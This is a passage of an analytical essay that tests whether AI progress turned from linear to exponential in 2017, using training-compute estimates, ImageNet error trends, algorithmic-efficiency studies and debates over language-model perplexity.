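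When developers disclose too little for either method, Epoch AI can estimate a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. It advises leaving these estimates out of any study of how compute affects benchmark scores, since the reasoning would be circular.

Some estimates could be far off. Epoch AI's 90% range is a factor of three in either direction for its most reliable figures and a factor of 31 for its least reliable. Errors matter less over long periods, though. The compute of the largest known training run has doubled about 30 times since AlexNet, and a threefold error is only 1.6 doublings.

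The figures usually cover only the final training run. Sevilla and colleagues left out the runs developers use to choose settings, because papers often don't report those runs.

### From estimates to doubling times

To find a doubling time, researchers plot each model's compute on a logarithmic axis against its publication date and fit a straight line. If the line rises by b powers of ten a year, the doubling time in months is 12 × log10(2) / b, or about 3.6 / b. For example, if b is 0.6, compute doubles about every six months.

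This calculation assumes exponential growth, so it will produce a doubling time even if growth was linear. Training runs from the middle of the period can test that assumption. In September 2016, nine months before the transformer, Google published a translation system called GNMT. Epoch AI estimates that it took 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP to train, about 14,000 times as much as AlexNet four years earlier. Linear growth between the two would have put the largest training run as of September 2014 at about half of GNMT's total, while exponential growth would have put it at about 5.6 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 1%.

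The largest model in Epoch AI's list by that date, another Google translation system called Seq2Seq, took 5.6 × 10^19 FLOP to train. The exact match is partly luck, since OpenAI's figure for the same system is about eight times lower, but both figures are far too small for linear growth. Training compute therefore did not grow linearly from 2012 to 2017, and the remaining question is whether its exponential growth became faster after 2017.

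### What the studies found

OpenAI studied 15 well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate how much. Training compute in this sample doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. That is about 18 doublings in about five years, or one every 3.3 months. Doubling every two years would have given only a sevenfold increase over the period OpenAI studied.

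The transformer had little to do with this growth. OpenAI listed it, at about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, among recent results that had used modest amounts of compute. That is 16 times what AlexNet used but less than 1/800 of what GNMT used.

By 2021, growth in training compute seemed to have stalled. Sevilla and colleagues report that Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's sample that year and found that GPT-3, which used the most compute of any model in 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. That is less than one doubling between 2017 and 2020, whereas OpenAI's rate would produce about ten in three years.

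Sevilla and colleagues then compared the years before and after 2016 with a larger sample. Compute doubled every 5.3 months among 20 models from 2010 to 2016, and every 6.7 months among 79 models from 2016 to 2022. The 95% ranges overlap (3.9 to 8.5 months and 4.9 to 10 months), so the difference could easily be due to chance. Among the very large models that began to appear in late 2015, compute doubled more slowly, every 10.7 months.

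They also divided the data in December 2017, which is closer to the date in the 2017 claim. Compute doubled every 3.7 months before that date and every 4.5 months after it. A single line through the whole period gives a doubling time of 5.7 months, slower than either part, which is possible because the two shorter lines don't meet. The first ends at about 10^21 FLOP and the second starts at about 5 × 10^19, which is 20 times lower. Very large models account for much of this gap, and without them it shrinks to a factor of five. The doubling times are then nearly the same, at 4.5 months before the split and 4.2 months after it.

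Epoch AI's 2024 report *Training compute of frontier AI models* tested this more formally. It compared steady exponential growth with three alternatives: a change in the growth rate at some date, a change in the growth rate with a sudden jump at the same date, and hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. Epoch AI scored each model with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit but penalizes extra parameters, and repeated the comparison on 1,000 random resamples of the data.

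For notable models in general, steady exponential growth had the best score, and each alternative beat it in fewer than half of the resamples. When Epoch AI allowed one change in the growth rate, the best fit was an acceleration in December 2018. But the 90% range for that date ran from 2013 to 2023, so the date is very uncertain. Epoch AI doesn't rule out an acceleration.

The result was much clearer for frontier models, which Epoch AI defines as those among the ten largest when released. Every resample favored a change in the growth rate over steady growth, and the change was a slowdown. Epoch AI dates the slowdown to 2018, with an 80% range from October 2016 to August 2019, and estimates that compute for frontier models grew 4.2-fold a year afterward. A fit to frontier models from 2010 to June 2020 gives 6.9-fold a year.

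The converted growth rates in this table make the studies easier to compare.

| Source | Period | Models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2012–2018 | 15 well-known systems | 3.4 months |
| Lyzhov | 2018–2020 | OpenAI's sample and seven newer models | Over 2 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2010–2016 | All models | 5.3 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2016–2022 | All models | 6.7 months |
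| Sevilla and colleagues | 2016–2022 | Very large models | 10.7 months |
| Epoch AI | 2010–2024 | Notable models | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI | 2010–2020 | Frontier models | 4.3 months |
| Epoch AI | 2018–2024 | Frontier models | 5.8 months |

Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that early deep learning experiments used little of the available compute, so they could expand quickly until training runs passed about 10^22 FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware.

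Language models are the main candidate for an exception, because their training compute grew so quickly after June 2017. But Epoch AI had few estimates for earlier language models, so its analysis starts with the transformer and gives no earlier growth rate for comparison. Individual models in Epoch AI's list support its suggestion that language models were catching up with other fields. Compute rose about 17,000-fold in the two years from GPT-1 to GPT-3, but GPT-1 was small for its time. Even GPT-2 used less than a third as much compute as GNMT had in 2016. From GNMT to GPT-3, compute rose 47-fold in 44 months, doubling about every eight months.

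The timing also fits poorly with a change in 2017. Apart from game-playing programs, no model in the list exceeded 10^22 FLOP until September 2019. GPT-3 used about 30 times that much eight months later. This burst of growth came more than two years after the transformer and followed three years in which the record for training compute outside games had barely risen.

### How much depends on AlphaGo Zero

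OpenAI and Lyzhov reached opposite conclusions largely because of where AlphaGo Zero falls in their data. OpenAI's trend line ends with three game-playing systems from the second half of 2017, the largest of which was AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov measured growth from AlphaGo Zero onward. Sevilla and colleagues give a similar explanation, noting that both samples were small and that both analyses assumed a single trend.

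Extending the comparison to GPT-4 shows the effect. The 300,000-fold increase that OpenAI reported implies that AlphaGo Zero took about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. This is 150 times as much, or about seven doublings in 65 months. The doubling time was about nine months after AlphaGo Zero, compared with 3.3 months before it.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it from secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. Epoch AI places this estimate in its least reliable category. But even if GPT-4 used 31 times as much compute as estimated, the doubling time after AlphaGo Zero would be 5.3 months, still longer than it was before AlphaGo Zero.

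The figure for AlphaGo Zero is a bigger problem because Epoch AI has published conflicting estimates. One of its analyses says AlphaGo Zero and its close relative AlphaGo Master were the first models above 10^23 FLOP, with more than ten times the training compute of any earlier model. But Epoch AI's list of models gives AlphaGo Zero only 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 200 times less than OpenAI's figure implies. Epoch AI's *Changelog*, which covers its database documentation up to July 2025, doesn't mention a revision.

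The lower figure may leave out the games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself. Epoch AI notes that most of the program's training compute went into simulating games to produce data. It is reasonable to count this compute, since DeepMind needed it to build AlphaGo Zero, but there is also a reasonable argument for leaving it out. People had already taken AlexNet's photographs and written most of GPT-4's text, so the developers of those systems needed little or no compute to produce their data. Counting the self-play games therefore makes AlphaGo Zero's training compute look unusually large by comparison.

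Whether training compute grew faster or slower after 2017 depends on which of the two figures we use for AlphaGo Zero. The next table splits the period from AlexNet to GPT-4 at AlphaGo Zero, once with each figure, and then at GNMT.

| Model in the middle | Training compute | Doubling time from AlexNet | Doubling time to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI's figure | 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.3 months | 9.0 months |
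| AlphaGo Zero, Epoch AI's lower figure | 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP | 5.8 months | 4.3 months |
| GNMT | 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP | 3.5 months | 6.7 months |

All three rows have the same start and end, with an average doubling time of 4.9 months. Growth seems to slow down after the middle model if that model is larger than the average rate would predict, and to speed up if it is smaller. OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero is about 60 times higher than the average rate would predict, so most of the apparent slowdown to nine months comes from this one program.

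The second row doesn't compare the largest models of each period, so its apparent acceleration after 2017 is not good evidence that growth sped up. If AlphaGo Zero took only 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, GNMT had already used ten times as much a year earlier. GNMT is then the better middle model, and with it the comparison shows growth slowing.

GNMT's figure is also a rough estimate. OpenAI knew how long a research version took to train and judged that the full system needed 10 to 100 times as much compute, so it used a value in between. At the low end, the doubling times would be about 4 months before GNMT and 5.8 months after it. At the high end, the slowdown would be larger.

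June 2017, when the transformer appeared, is the most relevant date for dividing the period to test the 2017 claim. Excluding the AlphaGo programs, GNMT was still the largest known training run at that point. The compute used in the largest known run doubled about every 4.1 months from AlexNet to June 2017, and about every 5.9 months from then until GPT-4. I would put little weight on the exact size of this difference, since it depends on three estimates, but the slower growth after June 2017 agrees with the slowdown Epoch AI found in frontier models.

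### More spending and cheaper chips

Training compute can grow because developers spend more or because each dollar buys more operations. Before the transformer, most of the growth came from using more chips. In 2016, for example, Google researchers used a program to train 12,800 small networks in search of a good design. According to OpenAI, this took 800 GPUs and 28 days, compared with two GPUs and about five and a half days for AlexNet. The search used 400 times as many GPUs for about five times as long, and each GPU was 2.7 times as fast, so it took about 5,400 times as much compute.

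From 2014 to 2016, as OpenAI explains, researchers gained little by spreading a training run over more chips. In 2016 and 2017, they eased this limit with new methods, including much larger batches of examples, and with specialized chips and faster connections between them. These advances made very large training runs practical at about the same time as the transformer appeared, but mostly didn't depend on it.

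Higher spending is still the main reason training compute is growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, while the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in compute for the leading language models. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three-quarters of that growth. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, found slower cost growth for the largest models, which would reduce the share to about two-thirds. These shares are rough because the figures cover different periods.

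The gains from cheaper hardware are also less steady than a yearly average suggests. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips.

The extra money mostly pays for larger clusters. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the number of chips per cluster is probably the most important source of growth in training compute since 2018, ahead of longer training and better hardware. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the increase to longer training runs, and thinks growth in compute could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

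The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, developers will have to devote a rising share of the world's new chips to their largest training runs or run them for longer. Neither can continue indefinitely, so training compute can't keep growing this much faster than the supply of chips.

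### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The newest estimates show no sign of an acceleration. Epoch AI's list, which runs to September 2025, contains 428 notable models published since 2010. Their training compute grew 4.4-fold a year according to Epoch AI's summary and 4.7-fold according to its detailed results. At either rate, compute doubled about every five and a half months. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of four- to sixfold for the fivefold growth among leading language models.

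According to Epoch AI, the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. Grok 4, released that July, has the largest published estimate of training compute, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This is 24 times as much as GPT-4 and a billion times as much as AlexNet. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest known training run doubled about every six months, almost the same rate as from the transformer to GPT-4.

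These last few years are the hardest to measure because the leading companies now disclose little. Epoch AI's list has no figure for GPT-5. For Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from the AI company Anthropic, Epoch AI gives a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, based on what it knows about Anthropic's smaller models. Its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet starts from comments that training had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". A company could have trained a model with more compute than Grok 4 without outsiders knowing.

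The size of the final training run may also be a worse measure of a developer's resources than it once was. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, a researcher explains that the big companies use much of their compute for experiments to find better training methods. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. If companies put a growing share of their compute into experiments, the largest training runs could grow more slowly even if total AI research compute keeps growing at the same rate.

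## Image recognition, speech and games from 2012 to 2017

Training compute grew exponentially from 2012 to 2017, but performance could still have grown linearly. Image recognition, speech recognition and game-playing led the field in those years. If progress was linear, scores in these areas should have risen by about the same amount every year.

### ImageNet winners from 2010 to 2017

In the ImageNet contest, a program could make five guesses about each photograph, and its top-5 error is the share of photographs for which no guess matched the label. The winning errors in the table come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organizers' account of the first five contests; *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, which introduced the 2015 winner; and ImageNet's 2016 and 2017 results. The last column is the negative base-2 logarithm of the error rate, which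 is the number of halvings needed to get from 100% to that rate.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Points gained | Share of errors removed | Negative log error (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | – | – | 1.83 |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% | 1.95 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% | 2.61 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% | 3.09 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 5.1 | 43% | 3.91 |
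| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% | 3.1 | 46% | 4.81 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 3.0% | 0.6 | 16% | 5.06 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.3% | 0.7 | 25% | 5.47 |

Measured in percentage points, progress slowed sharply. The winners' error rate fell by about five points a year in 2013 and 2014, by three in 2015, and by less than one a year in 2016 and 2017. A straight line fitted to the 2012 to 2017 results would give an error rate of about minus 3% for 2018, which is impossible.

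The logarithm comes much closer to a straight line. It rose from 2.61 to 5.47 in five years, or about 0.57 a year. A fitted line accounts for 97% of the variation in the logarithm, compared with 89% for the errors in percentage points. That difference means little with only six results, but the line for percentage points also misses systematically. It is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, as a straight line fitted to a curve would be.

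A steady rise in the negative logarithm means that the error halves at regular intervals. From 2012 to 2017 it halved about every 1.7 years, or every 1.8 years if we start from the 15.3% that AlexNet's makers achieved with extra training data. The number of photographs per mistake therefore grew exponentially, from about 6 for AlexNet to about 44 for the 2017 winner. The real contest shows the same three shapes as the hypothetical image classifier.

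The error's halving time rose from 1.4 years between 2012 and 2015 to three years between 2015 and 2017. Progress was already slowing when the transformer appeared, even on the logarithmic measure. Chance is unlikely to explain the slowdown because the test was large. For the 2014 winner, the organizers calculated a 99.9% confidence interval of 6.40% to 6.92%.

The pace also depends on how errors are counted. *Advancements in Image Classification using Convolutional Neural Network* (2019) lists results for single networks on ImageNet's validation photographs, which are separate from the contest's test set. AlexNet had a top-5 error of 18.2% and a top-1 error, which counts only the first guess, of 40.7%. A large SENet from 2017 had a top-5 error of 3.8% and a top-1 error of 17.3%. Between these two networks, the top-5 error halved every 2.2 years, but the top-1 error halved only every four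 years.

Contest results improved faster than single networks partly because teams could combine several networks. The 2017 winner was a small group of SENets, according to *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017), which introduced the design. The growing number of entries may also have helped, because more attempts make a very good result more likely. Park, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*, counted 29 entries in 2012 and 172 in 2016.

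Their slides also show that a related task, localization, improved on a different schedule. It requires a program to draw a box around an object as well as name it. The winning error fell from 43% in 2011 to 25% in 2014. The biggest one-year drop came in 2015, three years after AlexNet, when the error fell to 9%.

### The jump in 2012

AlexNet's 2012 result was a jump, unlike the trend that followed. That year's runner-up, which used older methods, had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's. Without AlexNet, the contest would have shown no progress that year.

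Comparing AlexNet with the runner-up is also the cleanest way to measure the jump, because both sorted the same photographs into the same categories. The organizers changed some of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and again in 2012, so part of the difference between one year's winner and the next could come from those changes. According to ImageNet's analysis of the contest, AlexNet did better than the runner-up in nearly every category.

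A drop in the error rate from 26.2% to 16.4% is about two-thirds of a halving. That would have taken about five years at the 2010 to 2011 pace and 14 months at the 2012 to 2017 pace. The earlier pace rests on only two contests, but the difference is large. AlexNet's lead was soon overtaken, but error rates kept falling much faster than they had before 2012.

The pace probably changed because other teams copied the method so quickly. The vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks like AlexNet. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* remarks that a new technique rarely takes over a field in about a year. Image recognition therefore had the sort of turning point that Harris and Raskin describe, with researchers adopting a shared approach, but it came in 2012.

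### Constantin's correction

Sarah Constantin (2017) surveyed how performance had changed in several areas of AI on her blog, srconstantin. She first wrote that progress in image recognition was slowing because accuracy was rising by less each year. Accuracy seemed to be following an S-shaped curve that was levelling off near human performance.

Constantin later added a correction, since gains in accuracy have to shrink near 100%. Using negative log error, she found that ImageNet results had improved roughly linearly from 2010 to 2016, apart from the jump in 2012. In a follow-up, she plotted six more image benchmarks the same way. All of them improved except possibly MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits. Some followed clearly straight lines.

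Progress on MNIST slowed even on a logarithmic scale. The best error rate roughly halved in about five years, from 0.7 to 0.8% in 1998 to 0.4%. The next halving, to 0.21% by the time of Constantin's survey, took more than twice as long.

Progress is "linear" in Constantin's sense if each year removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gives an example of how percentage points can mislead. A rise in accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is far more impressive than one from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points. The first divides the number of errors by about 500, while the second cuts it by less than half.

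Constantin's graph seems to support the "linear" half of the 2017 claim, but on the same scale, the "exponential" half would require the negative log error to curve upward after 2017. Constantin expected no such curve. She argued that adding GPUs doesn't make an algorithm smarter per GPU, so more resources should bring steady gains rather than accelerating ones.

### Speech recognition and games

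Constantin's survey also shows how much the trends varied between fields. She judged them by eye from published graphs, so her descriptions are approximate.

| Task | Measure | Trend | Jump from deep learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Negative log error | Roughly linear | Yes, in 2012 |
| Speech recognition | Word accuracy | Roughly linear | Yes, in 2011 |
| Chess | Elo rating | Roughly linear | No |
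| Go | Elo rating | Large gain with AlphaGo | Unclear once hardware is considered |
| Atari games | Score relative to a human's | Looks exponential | No earlier results to compare |
| Choosing sentences that answer a question | Accuracy | Roughly steady | No |
| Machine translation | BLEU | No clear trend | Unclear |

Progress on recognizing conversational speech had been levelling off until 2011, a year before AlexNet, when researchers added deep neural networks to their existing statistical models and errors dropped suddenly. Constantin describes the improvement after that as linear, with the systems still well short of human accuracy. She also says a graph from Nuance, which sold dictation software, could show exponential progress.

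By 2016, a Microsoft system got 6.3% of the words wrong on Switchboard, a standard set of recorded phone conversations. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, a later review by Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, gives 4.3% as the best result. That is about a third fewer errors. Three times, ImageNet winners had cut errors by more than that in a single year. On this test, at least, speech recognition shows no sign of accelerating after 2016.

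Games usually have a different scale, the Elo system, which rates players from their results against each other. Constantin explains it in terms of relative strength, 10^(E/400), where E is the rating. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score ten times as much as that opponent in games between them. A program that gains 200 points a year therefore improves linearly in Elo, but the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's grows exponentially, by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

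Steady improvement from 2012 to 2017 was not necessarily due to deep learning. The best chess programs improved without it, and their ratings rose roughly linearly for years, with a jump in 2008 that Constantin attributes to better hardware. Giraffe, a 2015 chess program that did use deep learning, was rated only 2412, about the level of the best programs in the late 1990s.

Progress was most sudden in Go. AlphaGo was much stronger than the leading programs before it, Crazy Stone, Pachi and Fuego, which searched through possible moves without neural networks or GPUs. Its rating was well above the earlier trend. But AlphaGo also used far more hardware and data, and its training compute was exceptionally high.

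Constantin cites Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, who argued that AlphaGo's strength was not very surprising given these resources. Brundage plotted the ratings of different versions of AlphaGo against the hardware they used. Multiplying the hardware by a given factor added about the same number of Elo points each time, or fewer. Progress in Go can therefore look like a jump when plotted against time, even though it looks gradual when plotted against hardware. The jump reflects DeepMind's decision to spend much more than earlier teams had, though it also required a program that could use the hardware well.

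The curve for Atari games looks the most exponential. Researchers subtracted the score from random play from both the program's score and a professional human tester's, then expressed the program's result as a percentage of the human's. If random play earns 100 points and the human 1,100, a program with 2,100 points scores 200%. A program that plays well enough can keep collecting points, so this measure, unlike accuracy, has no upper limit and can grow exponentially.

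Constantin suggests that the Atari trend could still be linear in Elo, because steady gains in Elo correspond to exponential gains in raw score. The comparison is loose, since an Atari score counts points in a game, not wins against an opponent. Even so, it makes the contrast between Atari and chess weak evidence that the two improved in different ways. The Atari curve also rose before 2017, so taken at face value it is an exponential trend in the supposedly linear period.

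### Reaching the same accuracy with less compute

Measuring algorithmic efficiency avoids some of these problems because it tracks progress in operations instead of scores. Researchers choose a level of performance and measure how much compute each new method needs to reach it.

Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI, trained their own AlexNet, which had an accuracy of 79.1% when allowed five guesses per image. They trained newer networks until each matched that accuracy. By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months, while the original rate of Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain from 2012 to 2019.

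The savings came from needing fewer passes through the training photographs, fewer operations per pass, or both.

| Network | Year | Saving in passes | Saving in operations per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

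GoogLeNet took about 2.6 times as many operations per pass as AlexNet, but it learned in so many fewer passes that it needed less compute overall.

These results fit exponential growth better than linear growth. If efficiency had risen linearly from 1 to 44 over seven years, the best network in 2014 would have been about 13 times as efficient as AlexNet. Exponential growth would have made it about 3 times as efficient, which is much closer to GoogLeNet's 4.3. Growth also didn't speed up after 2017. Efficiency doubled about every 14 months up to ShuffleNet v1, then took nearly two years to double again. The later period includes only two more networks, so the apparent slowdown could easily disappear with more data.

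The 44-fold figure also depends on how long AlexNet was trained and which training schedules the networks used. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The newer networks also used a smoother schedule for adjusting their parameters, which often made them two to four times as efficient, while AlexNet kept its original schedule. Better schedules are real algorithmic progress, but not all of the gain came from the new network designs.

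Erdil and Besiroglu estimated faster progress. They fitted a formula to image classifiers of different sizes and accuracies instead of fixing a single target, and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every nine months. Over five years, that would be a 100-fold saving, compared with about 13-fold at a 16-month doubling time. But their 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months, which corresponds to savings from 33,000-fold down to 5-fold over the same period. The 16-month estimate falls within that wide interval, and neither study is evidence that efficiency grew linearly before 2017.

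### ImageNet after 2017

The organizers retired the classification contest after 2017. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts a trained person's error rate at about 5%, and the winning error rate was less than half that by then. Researchers kept testing classifiers on the validation photographs, usually reporting top-1 accuracy.

The best top-1 accuracy in the review by Thompson and colleagues is 91.0%, from the 2022 model CoCa. Top-1 error fell from 17.3% with SENet in 2017 to 9.0% with CoCa, a drop of about 8 points in five years, compared with 23 points in the previous five. The slowdown is milder on the logarithmic measure, with error halving about every 5.3 years instead of every four. Neither scale shows the acceleration after 2017 that the claim implies, even though CoCa learned from far more images than the contest provided.

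The compute needed for each improvement helps explain the pace. Thompson and colleagues estimated from the error and compute of ImageNet models that halving the top-1 error takes more than 5,000 times as much compute, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1,500 to 17,500. That is about 12 doublings, so if compute for image classifiers doubled every six months, the error would halve about every six years, which is close to what happened after 2017.

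The gains on ImageNet's original test photographs carried over to new ones. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), researchers collected a new test set and found that accuracy on it rose linearly with accuracy on the old one. But errors in the labels could also make progress look slower than it was. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reports that higher scores had become a weaker sign of better recognition. When researchers rechecked the photographs, some recent models were more accurate than the original labels.

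Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabeled all 50,000 validation photographs and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. Some mistakes were obvious, but others took an expert to spot, such as a sidewinder labeled as a similar-looking viper. The wrong labels include those of the 3.8% of photographs that showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the photographs showed objects from more than one category, so a program could correctly name an object in the photograph and still be marked wrong.

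Of the 48,114 photographs with a valid category, about 4,150 had a wrong label. A classifier that always named something in the picture could therefore match at most 91.4% of the original labels. EVA-02, the best model that Volkov and colleagues tested, matched 91.3%.

However, EVA-02 was not close to perfect. Its accuracy was almost the same with the corrected labels because it made real mistakes but also matched many of the wrong labels. The published percentages imply that it matched wrong labels on at least 1,300 photographs. A classifier can learn to do this if its training photographs are mislabeled in the same ways, so gains above about 91% may come from imitating the labelers' mistakes.

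Recent progress is clearer on the photographs with a single, correct label. On these, EVA-02 had an error rate of 3.1%, 23% lower than the 4.0% of EffNet-L2, an older model. According to the original labels, EVA-02 made 15% fewer errors, so label errors had hidden part of the improvement. This comparison doesn't show whether progress sped up, because it includes no comparable results from before 2017.

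ImageNet can't measure new abilities, such as describing a picture or creating one from a written request. Someone who believes progress was exponential after 2017 could argue that these abilities were the important advances in vision in that period. But the same limitation applies to the years before 2017, when AlexNet's successors also made new applications possible while their yearly gains on ImageNet shrank.

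## Language models before and after the transformer

If progress changed pace in 2017, the change should be clearest in language, because the transformer was first designed for translation. Researchers also used some of the same language tests before and after that year.

One of these is the Penn Treebank, a collection of about a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*. A model learns from most of the text and then predicts the rest one word at a time. It is scored by its perplexity, the logarithm of which is its loss. If perplexity falls by the same percentage every year, the loss falls in a straight line. A lasting speedup in 2017 would make that line steeper, while a one-time gain from a better design would make it drop once and then continue at its old slope.

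### A trend that barely shows the transformer

In 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on AI safety, debated how suddenly advanced AI would arrive. Christiano expected fast but continuous change, while Yudkowsky expected abrupt jumps. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the overall rate of progress and asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" His rough impression was that progress had been faster from 2015 to 2017 than from 2018 to 2020, which is the opposite of the claim that it sped up after 2017, but he couldn't say exactly what had been faster.

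Christiano thought AI applications had so far depended little on single key insights. Yudkowsky offered the transformer as a counterexample, since it seemed to be the key to predicting text. A commenter on the debate replied that the transformer's effect is hard to see in the benchmark data. Penn Treebank results had improved roughly smoothly since at least 2014 and kept improving at about the same rate through late 2017 and 2018, when the first transformer language models came out.

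According to the comment, progress may still have been faster after 2017. Its data came from Papers With Code, a website that collected benchmark results, and went back only to about 2013, which leaves few years before 2017 to compare. But other records from before 2013 also show gradual gains, and the pace didn't look radically slower.

Matthew Barnett, who wrote many forecasting questions about AI, often used the Penn Treebank to make the same point. He posted a graph that ended in 2020 with GPT-3, which fell below the trend line. He agreed that this was a break, but "not a very shocking one", and estimated that ordinary progress would have reached the same perplexity one or two years later.

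The training data had also changed by then. The recurrent networks that set the earlier records learned from the Penn Treebank's own training text, which has less than a million words. GPT-2 learned from billions of tokens of outside text, thousands of times as much, and GPT-3 used even more. GPT-3's lead of a year or two therefore reflects a newer design, far more compute and far more text, and the graph can't show how much each contributed. A recurrent network trained on the same outside text would also have had an advantage over the earlier record holders.

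If the trend was as smooth as the comment describes, it is evidence against a sharp change in 2017, whether we plot perplexity or its logarithm.

### Whether perplexity misses what changed

The essayist Gwern Branwen objected strongly to Barnett's graph. He argued that people were impressed by what GPT-3 could do, such as learning a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and that its impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on the Penn Treebank. He challenged Barnett to name anyone who had predicted in 2018 that such abilities would appear at a particular model size.

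Branwen also described progress as "made out of stacked sigmoids", or S-shaped curves. On this view, each new method improves quickly and then levels off, so a trend stays smooth only if the next method arrives in time. The transformer may have kept progress from slowing after 2017, when recurrent networks might have reached their limits. No trend line could reveal this, because the trend would look smooth if the transformer replaced them in time.

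Another commenter, Vaniver, used revenue as an example. If GPT-3 was the first language model to succeed commercially, revenue would have stayed at zero for years while perplexity fell steadily, and nobody could have used the perplexity trend to predict when sales would begin. Barnett answered that every product goes from no revenue to some revenue, and that he expected the revenue curve to look continuous from then on.

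Barnett thought most useful skills would improve fairly smoothly as perplexity fell, though he allowed for exceptions such as arithmetic. He also found it suspicious that the quantity said to jump was usually one that nobody could measure. Edouard Harris replied that arithmetic is easy to measure and explained how it could appear to jump. Skill at arithmetic may rise continuously with model size, but developers increase size in large steps, so a new model can be moderately good at arithmetic when the previous one could barely do it.

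In the same discussion, a commenter called RomanS reported early results that were closer to a turn from linear to exponential. They came from BIG-bench, a set of about 200 text tasks contributed by many researchers. As models grew from 10 million to 10 billion parameters, their average score rose roughly with the logarithm of their size. Beyond 10 billion, it rose much faster, roughly in proportion to size.

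Lukas Finnveden suggested that the choice of tasks might explain this. If contributors preferred tasks that small models couldn't do but larger ones soon could, the average score would rise faster at about that size even without any general acceleration. He pointed out that the benchmarks OpenAI had used for GPT-3 showed no similar speed-up, apart from arithmetic. The early results also covered only about 90 of the tasks, and they compared models by size, not by date.

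Christiano accepted that people were surprised by how capable GPT-3 was. He thought its main lesson was that scaling trends had continued when pessimists, with weak arguments, expected them to break. The surprises that Branwen and Yudkowsky described came with GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. Nobody in the exchange pointed to a new ability that appeared in 2017.

### Translation

Translation scores don't show an obvious break either. The transformer gained about two BLEU points on the WMT 2014 English-to-German test, but Constantin found no clear trend in earlier scores, so it is hard to say how long such a gain would have taken without the transformer.

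Compute gives a clearer comparison. Hernandez and Brown, cited by Ho and colleagues, found that a 2017 transformer matched Seq2Seq, Google's 2014 translation network, on the English-to-French version of the test with 61 times less compute. The compute needed had halved almost six times in about 33 months, or once every five and a half months.

This is fast, but the comparison has only two points, so the saving could have come gradually from 2014 to 2017 or mostly at the end. Translation systems adopted attention between those dates, so some of the saving probably came before the transformer. The 61-fold gain is best attributed to three years of translation research, including the transformer.

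### How much less compute the same perplexity needs

During the debate, Christiano suggested measuring progress by how quickly the compute needed for a fixed task falls. Yudkowsky thought this would be "a cool thing to measure" but not obviously relevant to anything important. Ho and colleagues later measured it for language models from 2012 to 2023.

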